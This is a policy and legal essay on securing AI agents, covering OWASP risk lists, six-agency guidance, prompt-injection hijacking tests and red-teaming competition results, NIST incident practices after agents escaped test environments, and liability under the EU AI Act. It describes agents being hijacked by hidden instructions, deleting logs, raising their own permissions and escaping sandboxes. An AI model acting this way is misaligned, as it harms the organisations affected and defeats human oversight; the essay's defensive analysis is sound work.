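| Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action |
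| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues aims of its own |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite named incidents for six of the ten entries, including some involving Amazon's assistant Q and Google's Gemini. Several entries depend on features that a simple chatbot lacks. Memory poisoning, for instance, can affect an agent's work long after the attacker's message is gone.

OWASP still updates the older list. In the August 2026 edition, excessive agency rose to third place and prompt injection stayed first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because practitioners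 overrate the risk. The case for ranking excessive agency highly is stronger. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for identifying threats, but say its 2025 list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP had already published a separate list for agents almost five months before the guidance came out, and the agencies include it as further reading.

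### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the risks of agents into five groups. One group, privilege risks, comes from the access an agent holds. For example, if a calendar assistant needs to see only one user's meetings but can see everyone's, it exposes far more information when someone manipulates it. Attackers may also steal an agent's credentials and impersonate it.

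Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, an agent that sorts customer support requests checks its permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

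The third group covers behaviour, including unintended shortcuts, deception and obedience to malicious requests. The agencies imagine a dishonest employee who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee is not in the privileged IT group.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent may generate a false claim that the next treats as true. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

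Accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the invoice and a third pays the wrong supplier, each agent's log may show only part of the process. Full logs can be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find the relevant entry.

The groups overlap a good deal. The firewall example is also a privilege failure, since an agent that installs patches does not need to delete logs. Narrower access would reduce the harm in most of these cases, though it would be less help to an investigator trying to explain a wrong payment.

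### The procurement agent, step by step

The agencies' scenario for privilege risks is hypothetical, but it shows how several ordinary decisions can combine into a serious loss.

An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only at deployment. Least privilege would have limited the harm most at this point. If the agent's job is to compare orders with contracts, it needs to read the contracts but not change them. The agencies also recommend starting with little access, adding more as experience justifies it, and checking permissions again for every request.

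Other agents then begin to trust whatever the procurement agent does. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate every exchange with one another and that organisations put strict boundaries between agents with different functions. Authentication would prove that an approval came from the procurement agent, but not that the approval was correct. The agencies therefore also advise checking critical outputs against several sources. An agent that releases payments could, for example, compare the amount with the original order.

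Next, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and so gains the agent's privileges. The recommended defence is a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. Since an attacker may compromise a tool after its approval, the organisation should also check what tools send back and isolate components from one another.

The attacker now sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, because it uses its privileges to do things for the attacker that a normal user could not do. The agencies would require human approval before any high-impact action, and would have the agent receive special credentials only when it needs them. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because a manipulated agent might decide that none do. An employee asked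 to approve a change to a supplier's bank details, for example, could telephone the supplier first.

Finally, the fraud looks legitimate in the audit logs because a trusted agent carried out every action under its own identity. The agencies advise organisations to compare an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern, record which tools it used and what information it retrieved, and deny agents write access to logs. Denying write access would have made little difference in this case, because the logs accurately recorded that the agent had approved the payments but not who had induced it to.

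Least privilege cannot remove all of the risk. An agent that approves payments needs permission to approve them, and an attacker can misuse that permission. The organisation depends on spending limits, human approval and monitoring to manage the remaining risk.

### What builders and users should do

The agencies address their recommendations to developers, vendors and operators. Developers and vendors roughly correspond to providers under the AI Act, and operators to deployers.

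| Stage | Main audience | Examples of recommended measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | A separate identity for each agent; points at which a person can interrupt, approve or reverse its work |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests in an isolated environment; simulated attacks; a way to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Narrow access at first; explicit prohibitions; isolation of high-risk agents |
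| Operation | Vendors and operators | Continuous monitoring; human approval of high-impact actions; regular security tests |

At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic keys and add it to a register of trusted agents. Other systems can then refuse requests from unregistered agents. If ten agents share one password, an investigator cannot tell which of them acted, and an attacker who steals the password can impersonate all ten.

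During development, builders should test agents with different tools, levels of autonomy and environments. They should also try to find out everything an agent can do, for instance by running the same request several times and keeping the best result. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents may add little protection if they all run on the same model, as the shopkeeper and its lenient supervisor did in Anthropic's vending experiment.

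Operators take on more of the work at deployment. They should model how an attacker might use the agent, state what it must never do, and configure it to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They should specify who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns the risk. Once the agent is running, they should monitor its internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

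Much of this depends on what the vendor has built. The shop can choose a refund limit and name an employee to approve exceptions, but it cannot give its rented agent a separate identity if the product does not support one. The agencies therefore suggest that operators consult the design and development advice when choosing a product. A small company may still find the guidance hard to use, because it contains roughly a hundred unranked recommendations.

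### How easily attackers can hijack agents

The case for containment would be weaker if developers could make models reliably resist prompt injection. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported a test suggesting that developers were far from able to do this.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich. An agent received a legitimate task in a simulated office, travel, messaging or banking environment and came across data containing malicious instructions. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time.

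The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The 11% rate was therefore a measure of resistance to known attacks, and is little evidence of how the model would withstand an attacker who adapts.

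Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. CAISI warned against relying on such averages because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

These figures are dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attacks, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

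The fall from 81% to single digits exaggerates the improvement. CAISI's figure is for the best attack that experts had found, while the competition's figures count every attempt, including failed experiments. In most scenarios, participants also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing the attack, which made success harder. But they had advantages over real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

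A low success rate can still matter when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks which worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company using a cheaper, less robust model may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against a more robust one.

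Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best models have continued to improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind.

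Results across a wider range of models are much less reassuring. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Attackers can evidently also disrupt an agent's work without taking control of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also compromised in 8.4% of runs, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

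The choice of model now greatly affects the risk, and a company using one of the best models can reasonably give its agent somewhat more freedom than the January 2025 test would have justified. But a 2% chance of losing a customer database is still too high for most companies, so there is good reason to limit what a hijacked agent can reach even with the best models.

### Objections to the guidance

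#### Nobody has to follow it

The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies disclaim liability for any loss that results from relying on it.

The agencies can reply that standards for AI agents are still immature and that fixed rules could soon be out of date. Buyers can also use the recommendations to question vendors. This probably works for a bank or government department with its own security staff, but a small shop is unlikely to ask whether an agent uses short-lived credentials.

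#### Safety costs usefulness

An agent is useful because it can act without constant supervision, and every restriction reduces that benefit. The Record reports that the proposer of one defence against prompt injection acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* says that many US government agencies could gain enormous value from agents but don't use them because of a risk-averse culture and security fears.

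The six agencies put containment ahead of efficiency because they cannot yet predict how agents will fail. David C fears that language models could repeat the history of SQL injection. Many websites adopted databases before their developers had dealt with that vulnerability, and about a decade of data leaks followed before safer defaults became common. *Agent Security RFI*, a policy submission on agents, warns that without mature security frameworks, adoption may stall under excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

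The objection is strongest against the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would exclude much of the work companies most want agents to do, including work that a well-contained agent might do safely. The objection is weaker against the other advice. Taking away an email assistant's unneeded ability to send messages barely affects the user. Human approval takes time, but mainly for the few actions that could do serious damage.

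#### Companies already use agents for more

That advice seems to have come too late. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Keren Katz, who helped lead OWASP's agentic list, warned in December 2025 that companies often do not realise that agents are running on their systems.

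The agencies appear to have expected many organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. Otherwise, their advice on approving high-impact actions, isolating high-risk agents and protecting critical records would be largely unnecessary. An organisation that rejects the main restriction can therefore still use most of the guidance, and needs it more.

### Where the guidance asks more than the AI Act, and where less

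The guidance covers any agent built on a language model, including the many that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk tier. If a coding agent can change a company's live systems, the agencies would want the operator to restrict the agent's access, isolate it and require approval before it deletes anything important. For the shop's refund agent, they would want narrow permissions and a record of every tool the agent uses, in addition to the disclosure the Act requires.

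The agencies' guidance is also more specific than Article 15, which does not mention separate cryptographic identities or a new permission check for each action. It gives operators far more detailed security advice than the Act gives deployers, which partly answers the critics' complaint that the Act concentrates on providers.

The agencies are stricter than the Act about sensitive uses. Their advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks would probably rule out the hiring agent, which the Act permits if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

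The agencies are mainly concerned with protecting the organisation that uses the agent, and they offer much less to the people it affects. A hiring agent that is well protected against attackers could still rank women lower than men. The agencies do not recommend that agents identify themselves as artificial, or that employers tell candidates that an agent helped to rank them. They recommend monitoring for signs of bias, but not assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

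The Act also has legal mechanisms that the guidance lacks, such as conformity assessments and mandatory incident reports. The agencies recommend comprehensive logs and tested response plans, but they set no minimum period for storing logs and no deadline for reporting incidents. A company that follows their advice in full gains no presumption of conformity with the Act.

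## The view that standards should come before statute: the United States and Singapore

Officials in the United States and Singapore mostly see it as an advantage, at least for now, that guidance on agents is voluntary. They want engineers and companies to work out how to build secure agents before legislators decide which of those methods, if any, should be compulsory.

### The case for waiting

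Supporters of this view argue that agents change too fast for fixed law. A developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The EU then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. On this view, the EU legislated before anyone knew in detail how companies could comply.

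Standards can also do things that a statute cannot. A legislature can order every agent to identify itself, but a website can check the identity only if its software and the agent's use the same format. NIST's stated aim in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is for agents to "function securely on behalf of users" and work smoothly with one another. NIST also wants to cement US "dominance at the technological frontier".

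General law already punishes much of the harm that agents could do. An American employer that rejects candidates because they are women breaks discrimination law, whether a manager or an agent ranks them. A shop that deceives its customers through an agent breaks consumer law. A special statute for agents might therefore add paperwork while banning little that is now legal.

People who want strict regulation can also support agent standards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI, welcomed NIST's plan for agent security guidelines in its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026).

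### NIST's programme for agents

NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, works on it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. They plan to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols (shared rules for how agents exchange messages with tools and other agents), and research on agents' security and identity.

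The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST asked the public for information on human supervision, testing, monitoring and threats to agents, with replies due by 9 March, and planned meetings in April on what keeps banks, hospitals and schools from adopting AI. Most of the programme is still in draft or at an earlier stage.

| Work | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and authorisation | Blog post on design principles, 27 October 2026 | Concept paper published; a demonstration project may follow |
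| Control overlays for single and multiple agents | Project renamed, 20 October 2026 | No draft of either agent overlay listed |
| Taxonomy of attacks | Draft, 9 November 2026 | Open for comment until 18 December |
| Risk management framework 2.0 | Draft, 9 December 2026 | Open for comment |
| Practices for agent incidents | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Published; voluntary |

#### How an agent can prove for whom it acts

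Many companies let an agent work under an employee's login or a shared password. A supplier that receives an order then can't tell whether a person or an agent placed it, or who allowed it. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that warns the problem is growing and existing systems can no longer keep track of all software and machine identities.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence wants to find out how much of this problem existing identity standards can solve. One such standard, OAuth, lets a person give an app limited access to an online calendar without sharing their password.

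An agent could use the same method to buy stock. Suppose Maria, an employee, lets the shop's purchasing agent spend up to €500 with one wholesaler before six o'clock. The shop's identity system checks Maria's login and issues a token, a short digital document that names her, the agent, the wholesaler, the limit and the expiry time. It signs the token with the shop's private key. The agent sends the token with its order, along with proof that it holds its own key, so that a thief who copied the token could not use it. The wholesaler verifies the shop's signature and the agent's proof, and checks that the order is within the €500 limit. Its records then show that the agent acted and that Maria authorised it.

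This would give the wholesaler much better evidence than the disclosure the European Commission wants from agents, since an agent can make a false statement about its principal but cannot forge the signature. However, the token proves only that Maria delegated the task, so if a malicious web page leads the agent to order the wrong goods for €480, the order will still pass every check.

NIST's work on agent identity management is at an early stage. In October 2026 it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which was only the second post in a blog series on the subject.

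#### Overlays, attack names and risk management

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a control overlay can select controls from NIST's general catalogue (SP 800-53), modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. Under the catalogue, for example, an organisation reviews users' privileges at an interval it chooses. An agent overlay could require a review whenever the agent gets a new tool. That requirement would have helped the fictional company whose procurement agent kept its broad access after deployment.

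NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. The project page then listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for single agents or several agents working together. The predictive AI outline may still be relevant to some agents, because NIST gives CV review as an example of predictive AI. The builder of a hiring agent might eventually need two overlays, one for scoring candidates and another for acting on the scores.

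NIST has made more progress on vocabulary. The November draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It continues an older NIST series, but NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and has added a separate index for them. Shared names are useful because the "agent goal hijack" that OWASP lists, the "agent hijacking" that CAISI tested and the "prompt injection" that David C wrote about can all refer to the same attack. If a buyer asks two vendors how often such attacks succeed, the answers are comparable only if both vendors count the same thing.

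The risk management framework covers AI in general. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December to succeed the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which many companies use to organise their AI policies. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer using a hiring agent would put someone in charge of it, work out whom it affects and how, test its rankings, and decide which problems to fix and whether to keep using it. This advice is sensible but very general, and a company deciding which permissions to give an agent would learn more from an overlay.

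### Ten practices for agent incidents

The most concrete American guidance on agents outside the six-agency document deals with incidents. It followed a summer in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

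NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The table applies the practices to a company testing a coding agent.

| Stage | Practice | What it could mean for the company |
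|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit the agent's network access to a short list of approved addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Rehearse an escape; give outsiders a way to report one |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Raise an alert if the agent contacts an unknown server |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Make sure the agent cannot switch off the alert |
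| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the agent's logs before anyone resets the machine |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown of unwanted activity | Stop the agent and cancel its passwords |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before a restart | Close the gap and test that it is closed |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Tell the owner of the server what the agent did there |
| Report | 9. Notice to government | Inform the relevant agency |
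| Report | 10. Public information | Publish an account that other developers can learn from |

The detailed advice on technical controls assumes that agents are capable and persistent. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should use infrastructure only once where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for its next run, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. They should pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored.

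Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor agents under test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and companies to work with independent outside auditors.

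#### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The policies, controls or measures can be implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

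The last condition excludes prompt injection. If a customer hides text in a complaint telling the shop's agent to pay out €4,000, and the agent does so, it has followed an instruction, though a malicious one. If the agent instead finds an administrator's password and raises its own refund limit to settle a difficult complaint, the shop has had a control incident, because nobody told the agent to do that. If the payment service had rejected the password, the event would probably have been a near-miss, which the agencies define as an occurrence that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

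The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents because an AI system is the source of the former, while a computer system or its data is the target of the latter. NIST already has a definition and response guidance for attacks on systems. The remedies also differ. After a prompt injection, the shop needs to find the attacker and filter or isolate the material the agent reads. A control incident has no attacker, so the shop should ask whether the agent would do the same thing again.

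The distinction is useful but will sometimes be hard to apply. An investigator may not know for days whether an agent read a hidden instruction. Some cases will also be mixed, as when an attacker asks for one file and the agent breaks into a second server to get it. In its announcement, NSA (2026) also describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That wording could include a prompt injection and might exclude an escape that affected nobody. Companies should follow the definition in the guidance itself so that their incident counts are comparable.

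*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces NIST's work on incidents to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for AI to become part of existing incident response. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incident management in May. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's remaining tasks include clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

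#### The complaint that victims are left out

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". This is partly unfair, because one practice is to coordinate with affected parties and another includes a channel for them to report incidents. But both are tasks for the company whose agent did the damage. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network has to work out whose agent it is before it can use a reporting channel, and voluntary guidance gives the hospital no right to see the developer's logs or to compensation.

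Potential victims can prepare to some extent themselves. Companies can use a self-assessment from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, to check whether their response plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. Few existing plans probably cover this, since until recently most companies had no reason to expect such a break-in.

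### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital sector, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but IMDA says organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Its advice has four parts. An organisation should assess and limit the risks before it starts, for instance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools. It should make people meaningfully accountable for the agent. It should apply technical controls, including tests before release, a gradual launch and monitoring afterwards. And it should enable users to use the agent responsibly.

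Most of the advice is for the organisation that deploys an agent, whether it built the agent or bought it. Within it, senior managers decide what agents may do, product teams design and test them, security staff protect them, and employees use them within the rules. The organisation's contracts with model developers, agent vendors and tool suppliers should set out who is responsible for what. The people who deal with an agent also have responsibilities, but the organisation must first equip them to meet these. Customers need to know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it fails. Employees who work with it need training, partly so that they keep the skills to notice its mistakes.

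At the online shop, the owner would set the €100 refund limit and decide that the agent may not close accounts. The software company would test whether the limit holds and promise in the contract to report security problems. An employee who approves larger refunds would learn which errors to look for.

This division of duties partly addresses Gardhouse and colleagues' complaint that the AI Act requires too little of deployers, who often control an agent's permissions. Its weakness is that it relies on contracts. A large bank can demand test results and logs from a vendor, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another product.

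Singapore is willing to legislate on some AI harms. In 2024 its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections, a narrow law against a harm that was already easy to describe. Harm from agents has so far been more varied, which is a reasonable argument for waiting. That argument is weaker for areas such as payments, where the likely losses are fairly clear.

### Binding law in California and New York

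The American approach is less voluntary than the federal programme alone, because two large states have passed laws regulating the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

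| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
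| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties but not to either state law.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Several provisions describe what an agent could do, although the law does not regulate agents as a category. Catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The framework must also cover risks from models used inside the company, and developers must regularly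 send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. This is somewhat firmer than the EU Code of Practice, which may not require a full report on an internal model until its release.

Neither law applies to most agents. Neither the hiring agent nor the refund agent could plausibly cause a catastrophe on this scale, and the companies that build and use them are not frontier developers. Even a serious escape, such as an agent breaking into a company and copying its files, may fall outside California's incident rules. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in a test designed to produce it.

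#### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states at risk of losing broadband funding and directed officials to propose a national law that would override conflicting state rules.

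An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or a court would have to strike them down. Supporters of a single national rule are right that fifty sets of duties would burden small companies most, but these two laws are poor examples of that problem because they apply to very few developers and are now similar. If Congress replaced them with voluntary standards alone, the public would lose the reports and penalties for little added consistency.

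### What gives a voluntary standard force

A voluntary standard can still become hard to ignore, most directly through procurement. US federal agencies must already choose security controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, so a finished overlay for agents would fit into their existing process, and they could require suppliers to follow it. A vendor that had changed its product for the government would probably sell the same version to everyone else. Private buyers can also write a standard into their contracts, which makes violating it a breach of contract even if the standard is officially voluntary.

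Supervisors can also exert pressure without a new statute. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect, especially in finance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a framework for bank examiners, for example, with sixteen components that range from permitted uses to testing and internal audit (OCC, 2026). The OCC presents these as considerations for examiners' judgement, but a bank that gave an agent unlimited access to customers' accounts would still have to explain that decision to an examiner who had read the framework.

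The OCC also ranks risk differently from the AI Act, by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has handed over, and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits agents better than the EU's list of sensitive uses, under which the power to move money does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

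Courts are a slower route. In a negligence case, a US court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what that requires. If an agent with unrestricted access deleted a client's records, the client could point out that several government agencies had recommended least privilege. A company could also lose a case for omitting a precaution that few of its competitors take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them.

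A statute can give a standard more legal force without copying its contents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and developers can be fined for breaking those frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The choice between standards and statute is therefore less stark in these states than the debate suggests.

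All of these routes need a standard specific enough to apply, and the argument from speed is only partly right. NIST, NSA and CISA produced the incident practices within a few months of the escapes, much faster than a legislature could have acted. But the concept paper for the overlays was more than a year old when NIST renamed the project, and the project page still listed no agent draft. Detailed standards take time because many parties must agree on them, whether or not a law depends on them.

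When companies ignore a voluntary standard, others often bear the cost. A developer that skips single-use infrastructure saves money on every test, while the organisation its agent breaks into pays for the clean-up. Procurement does not help that organisation, because it never bought anything from the developer. General law may help it afterwards, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry will show how well. But the main US computer crime statute mostly requires intentional or knowing access, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent acted without instructions. There is already a strong case for a few binding duties to address harm to outsiders, such as reporting break-ins and preserving the logs, and legislators could impose them without settling how anyone should build an agent.

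## Who answers when an agent built by several companies causes harm

A duty to report a break-in, or to pay for the damage, works only if it is clear who has that duty. This is harder to establish with agents because several companies are usually involved. One trains the model, another builds the agent, others supply its tools, and an employer or shop uses it.

Some argue that the AI Act's division of duties between providers and deployers is enough. Nannini and colleagues broadly agree, since they treat the model and the agent as two regulated objects with separate duties. Others argue that responsibility is lost among the model maker, the agent builder, the tool supplier, the employer and the person at the keyboard. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard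 to hold any one of them responsible.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of responsibility. The Act's roles settle much about which company answers to a regulator for breaking a rule, but very little about which company must compensate the people harmed.

### A hidden instruction in a job application

Suppose that in spring 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, an employer uses a hiring agent to screen applications. A software company built the agent on a model bought from a supplier and connected it to another firm's email tool. One CV contains a prompt injection, a line of white text with an instruction to send the full list of applicants to an outside address "for verification". The agent follows the instruction, and by the time a recruiter notices, an outsider has the names, home addresses and salary histories of 2,000 candidates.

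Suppose also that each company held part of the explanation.

| Company | What it knew | What it could have done | What it needed from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its latest update made the model slightly worse at resisting instructions hidden in documents | Delay the update or warn its customers | That a customer had connected the model to applicant records and outgoing email |
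| Agent builder | The agent read files from strangers and could email anyone | Let the agent send only set messages, each about one candidate | The model maker's test results and the email tool's security settings |
| Tool supplier | The tool could block attachments from automated senders, but this setting was off by default | Switch the setting on, or explain it prominently | That an agent would choose the recipients |
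| Employer | The agent could see every applicant, including those for vacancies long closed | Limit access to open vacancies | The agent's known weaknesses and a readable log of what it sent |

The builder has the most to explain. As the provider of a high-risk system, it had to manage foreseeable risks under Article 9, and by 2028 nobody will be able to call prompt injection unforeseeable. Article 15 also required it to protect the agent against outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour. The builder may also have to report the leak, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

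Article 53 required the model maker to give builders up-to-date information about the model's capabilities and limitations. If the maker knew about the decline and did not tell them, it may have breached that duty. The attack's success proves little by itself, since no current model resists every attempt.

The tool supplier has no role of its own under the Act. Its only likely duty there is to agree with the builder on what information and help it will provide, and that duty does not apply if the supplier published the tool under an open-source licence.

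Under Article 26, the employer had to follow the builder's instructions and monitor the agent. If the instructions required the employer to restrict access to open vacancies, it may have breached that article. Under the GDPR, the employer is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It must keep the data secure, report a risky leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, and tell the candidates if the risk to them is high. The applicant who planted the text probably committed a crime, but may well have applied under a false name.

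In this case, the four companies' responsibilities overlap, and any one of them could have prevented the leak. Proof is the harder problem, because an authority investigating the builder would want to know how the model had changed, and only the model maker could explain that.

### How a company becomes the provider

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

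- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that resells the hiring agent under its own brand would be an example, though the agency and the builder can allocate the duties differently by contract.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. An employer might do this by adding a tool that scores recorded interviews, if the builder had not planned for such a change.
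- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might do this by setting a general office agent to rank applicants.

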